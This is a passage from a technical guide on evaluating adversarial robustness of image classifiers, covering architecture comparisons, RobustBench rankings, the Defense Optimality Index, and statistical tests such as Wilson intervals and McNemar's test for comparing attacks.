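That paper, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), found that the strong data augmentation recommended for ordinary transformer training harms adversarial training. Augmentation means altering the training images, for example by mixing two of them. With the usual recipe, XCiT-S12, a small vision transformer, reached 28.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 35.5% for a ResNet-50. A lighter recipe raised the transformer's robust accuracy by 13.1 points, putting it above the ResNet-50.

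*RobustART* (2021) used the same training settings for all the architectures it compared. This removes one source of bias but does not solve the problem, because settings developed for ResNets may suit transformers badly. Similarly, default settings can weaken an attack on an unfamiliar model.

Robustness also varies widely within each family. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Both normally begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Replacing this step with a few convolutional layers, along with changes to the training scheme, made both families more robust. The modified ConvNeXt did best under ℓ∞, the norm used in training, but the modified transformer did best under norms not used in training.

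The smallest modified ConvNeXt, with 28.6 million parameters, reached 50.2% robust accuracy at 4/255, almost 15 points above the ResNet-50 in the earlier comparison, which is also convolutional and about the same size. A test of one ResNet against one transformer is therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more closely matched comparison on CIFAR-10. It compares a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, with a leading WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers), WRN-70-16. The two models were trained in nearly the same way, with the same kind of adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs. ViT-B/2 had a third as many parameters as WRN-70-16 but reached a slightly higher robust accuracy at 8/255, 71.31% compared with 70.69%.

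The match was not exact, because Wu and colleagues trained the transformer with a different optimiser, Lion. With the usual one, SGD, its ordinary accuracy was only 75.06%, compared with 94.35% with Lion. They also chose a different value for β, which controls the weight given to robustness in training. Across the five values they tried, the transformer's robust accuracy ranged from 70.69% to 71.31%, so the worst value would have removed its lead. They compared these settings by test accuracy, which may make the best one look slightly better than it is.

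The following table compares the near-matched difference between architectures with the effects of other changes:

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10, from no synthetic images to 90% | 16.9 points |
| Training recipe | XCiT-S12 on ImageNet, from the usual recipe to a light one | 13.1 points |
| Training length | ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10, from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs | 1.2 points |
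| Model size | ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-10 | 0.9 points |
| Architecture | WRN-70-16 to ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 | 0.6 points |
| Optimiser | WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, from SGD to Lion | 0.1 points |

The first row uses PGD and the others use AutoAttack, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Even so, training data and recipe mattered far more than the choice between these two architectures.

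Several changes combined can have a much larger effect. With the larger model and 10,000 epochs, Wu and colleagues raised the transformer's robust accuracy to 74.97%. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Comparing that model with an ordinary ResNet would mostly measure the effects of scale and data.

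Input resolution can also affect robustness. Singh and colleagues found that a trained ImageNet model became more robust when tested on larger images, although the gains shrank as the images grew. Two networks tested at different resolutions may therefore differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to their architecture.

### Attacks that work on one family and fail on another

Architecture also affects how well an attack searches for adversarial examples. An attack tuned on ResNets may stop too early or get stuck on a transformer, which will then look more robust than it is.

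In the earlier untargeted tests of sparse attacks, PGD-ℓ0 succeeded on 46.5% of images against a vision transformer and 74.0% against a ResNet-50, while σ-zero succeeded on every image against both models under the same limit. PGD-ℓ0 therefore missed more adversarial examples on the transformer, and a tester who used only that attack could have concluded that the transformer was harder to fool.

The same thing can happen when a convolutional network has an unusual component. One model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list adds a neural ODE block to an existing WideResNet. The block computes its output by solving a differential equation. The model's robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when the test also included adversarial examples that APGD had built on the original WideResNet. The model ranks sixteenth on the April 2026 list by the lower figure and would rank fifth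 by AutoAttack's.

To detect such cases, a tester can run several different attacks on at least one model from each family. If all the attacks do worse on transformers, the transformers are probably harder to attack. If only one does, the cause is more likely that attack or its settings.

### RobustBench and its leading models

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under untargeted attacks with fixed perturbation budgets, and provides many of them for download. Its curators run AutoAttack on each model and also accept lower accuracies found by other attacks. The table gives both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest found by any attack.

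Croce and colleagues limit the RobustBench list to models that standard attacks can test reliably. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time it is given the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The rules make results easier to compare, but an attack that does well on RobustBench models may still fail on the excluded defences.

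In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, 20 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 list and 30 on the ImageNet ℓ∞ list. The table below shows the leading models and their accuracies in per cent. The first two rows come from RobustBench's list of April 2026 and the last two from Bunzel's paper of July 2026, which uses only AutoAttack's figures.

| List and position | Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
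|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, first | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, second | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, first by AutoAttack | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, first by AutoAttack | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | – |

MeanSparse is an operator that developers add to a trained network. It removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their averages, which can also block the gradient. On CIFAR-10, APGD with an approximate gradient for this step reduced the robust accuracy of the model in the second row from 75.28% to 73.10%, which moved the model out of first place. The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse may therefore also be too high.

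The top-ranked ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both keep about 79% of their ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack (73.71/93.68 and 62.12/78.80, respectively). This doesn't show that they are equally robust, because the ImageNet test allows changes half as large per value and has 100 times as many classes.

The leading models on RobustBench may not be the most robust in the literature. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10, and the billion-parameter ImageNet model reached 71.0%, both higher than the leaderboard's top figures. The best transformer on the April 2026 CIFAR-10 list, XCiT-L12, ranks only 44th, with 57.58%. Someone who relied on the list alone would badly underestimate what transformers can achieve.

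Some of the models are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller variants of these two, or models built on their trained weights. A tester who takes the top ten could end up with many similar models, and an attack that works well on one will probably work well on the others.

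### Model rankings that change with the budget

RobustBench's ranking holds only for the perturbation budgets it uses. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and that all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

Some models will inevitably change rank as the perturbation budget changes. At a budget of zero, the order depends only on ordinary accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.6 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 8.5 for the ImageNet models, compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. At very large budgets, most models' accuracy is close to zero, so a few images can move a model several places. The rank changes show that the order is unstable, but they don't measure the differences in accuracy.

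The ranking of two CIFAR-10 models, C19 and C9, reverses as the perturbation budget grows. C19 was trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and C9 to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. Under AutoAttack at the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for C9. C19's accuracy falls faster beyond that budget and C9 overtakes it, which a single test at 0.5 would not show.

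### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank models over the whole curve. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that their attacks found on each model, then keep the largest of these distances. The resulting curve, the defence frontier, describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model. The index is

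DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

Both areas extend to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. As with attacks, each area is a mean distance, so the DOI is the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. Suppose two models have these distances on four images, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
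| Model P | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Model Q | 0 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| Defence frontier | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 7.5 | 1.00 |

At a budget of 4/255, P has a robust accuracy of 75% and Q has 50%. Q still has the higher DOI because fooling it on the fourth image takes a large perturbation. The index removes the need to choose a single budget, but it gives a lot of weight to images with large distances.

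Adding a more robust model to the comparison raises the frontier and lowers every other model's DOI by the same factor, so their order stays the same. This is an advantage over AttackBench's optimality score, where adding a new attack can change how the other attacks rank.

On the real models, ranking by DOI often gives a different order from ranking by robust accuracy at a single budget. Under ℓ2, C9 has a DOI of 60.4% and C19 has 59.5%, even though C19 was far ahead at a budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, I3 has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 53.9%, but only the fourth-highest DOI, 75.0%. I4 has a robust accuracy of 51.3% at that budget and a DOI of 79.5%.

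A model's rank can change even more from one norm to another. These are DOI ranks among the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Trained to resist | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but is in the bottom half under every other norm. Each of these models does best under the norm it was trained against, although C8 and C11 also do well under two other norms. *Auto-ART* likewise reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Calling a model "robust" without naming the norm can therefore be misleading.

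Curves can also save computation when a tester wants to know whether a new model improves on an old one. More passes can only lower a model's measured curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running the remaining passes. Scionis and colleagues show this for C9 and C6 under ℓ∞, where the first third of the passes is enough to reject C9. A new model that looks better after 4,000 passes still needs the full test.

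### The case for one fixed budget

The main argument for a fixed budget is that it can rule out perturbations large enough to change the correct answer. The DOI has no such limit, so it can reward a model for keeping its prediction after the image has become hard to recognise. In the example, Q's lead comes entirely from a perturbation of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

A fixed budget also matches how developers train many of these models, which is often to resist changes of up to 8/255. Keeping the same budget for years lets researchers compare new models with old ones without retesting them all.

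A tester who also wants an area can measure it only up to a stated maximum distance, as in the ranking of attacks. With a maximum of 8/255, Q's distance on the fourth image counts as 8, which reduces Q's mean to 3.5. P's mean stays at 5.0, so P ranks first, as it does at 4/255.

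## Sample size, repeated runs and what to report

Even a well-matched test can rank the wrong attack first by chance, because it uses only a sample of the possible images. In the decision-based comparison on CIFAR-10, RLGPA succeeded on 99 of 100 images and SparseEvo on 95, with 2,000 queries and at most 153 changed values. A different 100 images might have reversed that order.

### Confidence intervals for a success rate

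A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the success rate on all images of the same kind. If testers drew many random sets of images and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For k successes on n images, the Wilson interval is

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

This gives 94.6–99.8% for RLGPA and 88.8–97.8% for SparseEvo, so the intervals overlap. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. For 99 successes out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 101%.

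The margin of error is widest at a success rate of 50%, where it is about ±10 points on 100 images, ±3.1 on 1,000, ±1.4 on 5,000 and ±1.0 on 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many images.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect for transfer attacks. They drew 1,000 images at random from 19,025 suitable ImageNet images and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Between the lowest and highest draws, transfer success differed by up to 12.5 points and the mean ℓ2 perturbation by up to 1.01. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 12 points across 10,000 draws if the success rate were near 50%. The success rates in two papers that each draw 1,000 images would usually differ by less than 4.4 points.

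### Comparing success image by image

Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two attacks on the same images. Some images are easy or hard for both attacks, so the two success rates share much of their uncertainty, which cancels out in the difference. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a paper on defences, accuracy was about 2 points lower on 200 CIFAR-10 images than on 500 or 10,000, but the gain from better settings was about 3 points at all three sizes.

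McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds. Suppose two attacks have these results on 1,000 images:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 490 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 470 |

A's success rate is 52% and B's is 50%. Their separate intervals, 48.9–55.1% and 46.9–53.1%, overlap over about two-thirds of their width. But of the 40 images on which the attacks differ, A wins 30. If the attacks were equally good, each of those images would be equally likely to go either way. With b wins for A and c for B, the test statistic is

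z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 20/√40 = 3.16.

If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.0016 (the p-value). The paired 95% interval for A's lead is 2.0 ± 1.2 points. Treating the results as coming from two unrelated sets of images would widen it to 2.0 ± 4.4 points.

That p-value comes from a large-sample approximation. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.0022. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that, which gives 0.0015. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. When the exact test was run at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences unnecessarily often. The mid-p test came closer to 5% without exceeding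 it, and they recommend it for any situation.

Readers can sometimes apply the test to published totals. RLGPA failed on one image and SparseEvo on five. If SparseEvo's five include RLGPA's one, the split is 4 to 0 and the mid-p value is 0.06. Otherwise the split is 5 to 1 and the mid-p value is 0.13. Neither value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so these results do not establish that RLGPA is better at that limit.

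With the mid-p test, a lead of four images or fewer cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the test set. MALT's leads over AutoAttack on three ImageNet models are three, three and one images, so none of them is significant at that level.

### Comparing perturbation sizes

For perturbation sizes, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account how much the attacks differ on each image. Suppose two attacks need these ℓ2 distances on eight images:

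| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Attack B | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| B minus A | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rank of the difference | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The tester ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks for each sign. The positive differences have a rank sum of 35, and the one negative difference has a rank of 1. If the attacks were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Only 4 of the 256 possible combinations of signs are at least this uneven, so p = 4/256 = 0.016. The mean distances, 0.58 and 0.62, are close compared with the variation between images, but A is better on seven of the eight images.

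If only one attack fails on an image, the tester can give that difference the highest rank. The test excludes images with no difference, including those on which both attacks fail. The p-value does not measure the size of the advantage, so a paper should also report the median difference.

Zhou and colleagues used this test on versions of RLGPA. The full version succeeded on 59 of 100 images, and a version whose network received no information about the attack's progress succeeded on 44. The Wilson intervals, 49–68% and 35–54%, overlap. The full version changed fewer values than the other on 66 images, more on 25 and the same number on 9 (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). The test on sizes is much more sensitive here because it uses the number of changed values on every image, while the success rate depends only on whether that number is below 31.

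### Seeds and models

Repeating an attack on the same images measures only the variation from random choices, such as the starting point. The seed, which is the number that initialises the random-number generator, fixes these choices. If an attack succeeds on exactly 50 of 100 images with every seed, its success rate on other images is still uncertain by about ±10 percentage points.

Variation between seeds is often small. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports four runs on each of four defended CIFAR-10 models, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 points in robust accuracy, or one image in 10,000. *Square Attack* (2019) reports ten runs on an adversarially trained MNIST model, with standard deviations of 0.1 points under ℓ∞ and 1.4 under ℓ2.

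Attacks that train a network can vary much more. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains a network to generate perturbations. With different seeds, accuracy under one version of the attack varied by about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 but by more than 4 on a set of aircraft photographs. Zhou and colleagues also ran RLGPA with five untrained networks differing only in seed. The median number of changed values averaged 217.5 across the five, but with the best seed it was 29, close to the trained network's 24.5. Someone who tested only that seed might have concluded that training barely helped.

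Several runs on one image do not count as several images. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of transfer attacks on deepfake detectors, used three seeds on each of 713 images. It took the majority result for each image and calculated confidence intervals from those 713 results rather than all 2,139 runs. At a rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±3.7 percentage points. Treating all the runs as independent would give ±2.1.

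A paper should also state how it combined the runs. If each of three independent runs has a 60% chance of success on every image, taking the majority result gives a success rate of about 65%, and taking the best result gives about 94%. Keeping the best of three is legitimate, but it uses three times the computation of a single run.

Neither more images nor more seeds can show how an attack will do on other models. These are ℓ0 optimality scores from AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 models:

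| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarially trained, for unseen attacks | k-WTA | Adversarially trained, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN, AdvLib | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.834 | 0.928 | 0.784 |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 0.510 | 0.869 | 0.426 | 0.910 | 0.618 |

Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, so sampling error over images is small. But FMN's lead varies between models, from 0.41 to −0.02, so a paper should report the result for each model as well as the average.

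Results can also depend on the training seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports an 83-point gap in certified robustness between the best and worst of ten seeds. Attack results may vary less, because certified robustness counts only images with a proof that no small perturbation fools the model.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Confidence intervals and p-values are valid only if the tester did not choose which test to report because of its outcome. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, a tester who draws ten random sets of 1,000 images and reports the best result will overstate the rate by about 2.4 percentage points on average. Selecting easy images can inflate the rate by more. Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks transfer more often, and with smaller perturbations, on images where the model's second-highest probability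 is close to its highest.

The same problem arises with target classes and with thresholds, since a different sparsity limit can reverse a ranking. Ozbulak and colleagues drew a new random target when an attack failed, allowing up to five attempts per image. This was reasonable because they were collecting examples and measuring untargeted transfer. In a targeted test, retrying this way would raise a 30% success rate to 83% if the attempts were independent.

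Zhou and colleagues kept their original setting for RLGPA instead of switching to the one that scored best on the evaluation images. Restoring larger groups of values at a time raised the success rate on those images from 59% to 63%, but the paired difference was not significant (p = 0.09). To test whether RLGPA's network learns, they used 20 validation images to choose a version and 20 other images to test it.

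If a paper makes many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. *ARMOR++* corrects for 12 comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. To count as significant, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/12 (about 0.004), the next at most 0.05/11, and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that result and all the remaining ones are treated as not significant.

### Keeping the same images

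Later researchers can make paired comparisons only if they know which images the earlier test used. Cinà and colleagues point out that arbitrary subsets are hard to reconstruct without a list of image numbers, and that a dataset's contents may change over time. Sharing the images themselves could breach their licences.

AttackBench instead relies on the image hashes mentioned earlier, which are 512-bit codes computed with the standard SHA-512 function. Changing even one pixel value produces a completely different code, and in practice two different images will not share one. A later tester can compute the codes for a copy of the dataset and select the images that match. If an image has no match, it may have been resized or cropped differently. Anyone with two result files can also use the codes to match the distances image by image and run a paired test.

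### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented attack, E, and compares it with an invented baseline, F. All the settings and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal and target rule | Untargeted; the search uses no target classes |
| Norm | ℓ2, minimum-norm, pixel values from 0 to 1, measured at 32×32 pixels |
| Access | White-box, with gradients; no substitute models |
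| Computation | At most 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image for each attack |
| Tuning | None; default settings for both attacks |
| Models | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 and vision transformer (ViT), with links to the weights |
| Images and denominator | 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, chosen before any attack; all count, and misclassified images have distance 0 |
| Seeds | 1, 2 and 3; main results use seed 1, chosen in advance |
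| Code version | Attack code 1.2.0, PyTorch 2.8 |
| Full curve | Plotted until it stops falling; file gives each image's SHA-512 code and distance |

| Result for attack E | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Success at 0.5 (95% interval) | 32.0% (29.2–35.0%) | 25.0% (22.4–27.8%) |
| Success at 1.0 (95% interval) | 62.0% (59.0–65.0%) | 55.0% (51.9–58.1%) |
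| Success at 0.5, seeds 2 and 3 | 31.9%, 32.1% | 24.7%, 25.1% |
| Failures with no size limit | 0 | 4 |
| Median distance, failures counted as infinite | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Median share of colour values changed, successful attacks only | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Images at 0.5 on which only E / only F succeeds | 18 / 6 | 9 / 7 |
| McNemar mid-p value | 0.015 | 0.63 |

At a budget of 0.5, E beats F on the ResNet-18, even after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for two comparisons. The results do not establish a difference on the ViT.

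### Checking a published table

A reader should check first for problems that would make the numbers incomparable, and only then look at the gaps between them:

1. Find the goal. All rows should be untargeted, or all should use the same target rule.
2. Check the norm and the unit, including whether ℓ0 counts pixels or colour values.
3. Check that the attacks use the same models, images and denominator.
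4. Compare access and computation, including substitute models, restarts, tuning and queries on earlier images.
5. Look for signs of a broken attack, such as failures with no size limit or a success rate far below the one in its original paper.
6. See whether the order holds at other budgets, and how the paper counts failures in its means and medians.
7. Convert each percentage gap into a number of images. If it is more than four, look for a paired test or the results for each image.
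8. Check whether the lead holds on several models, and with several seeds if the attack is random.
9. Find out when the researchers chose the images, thresholds, targets and settings. If they chose them after seeing the results, the lead needs confirmation on new images.
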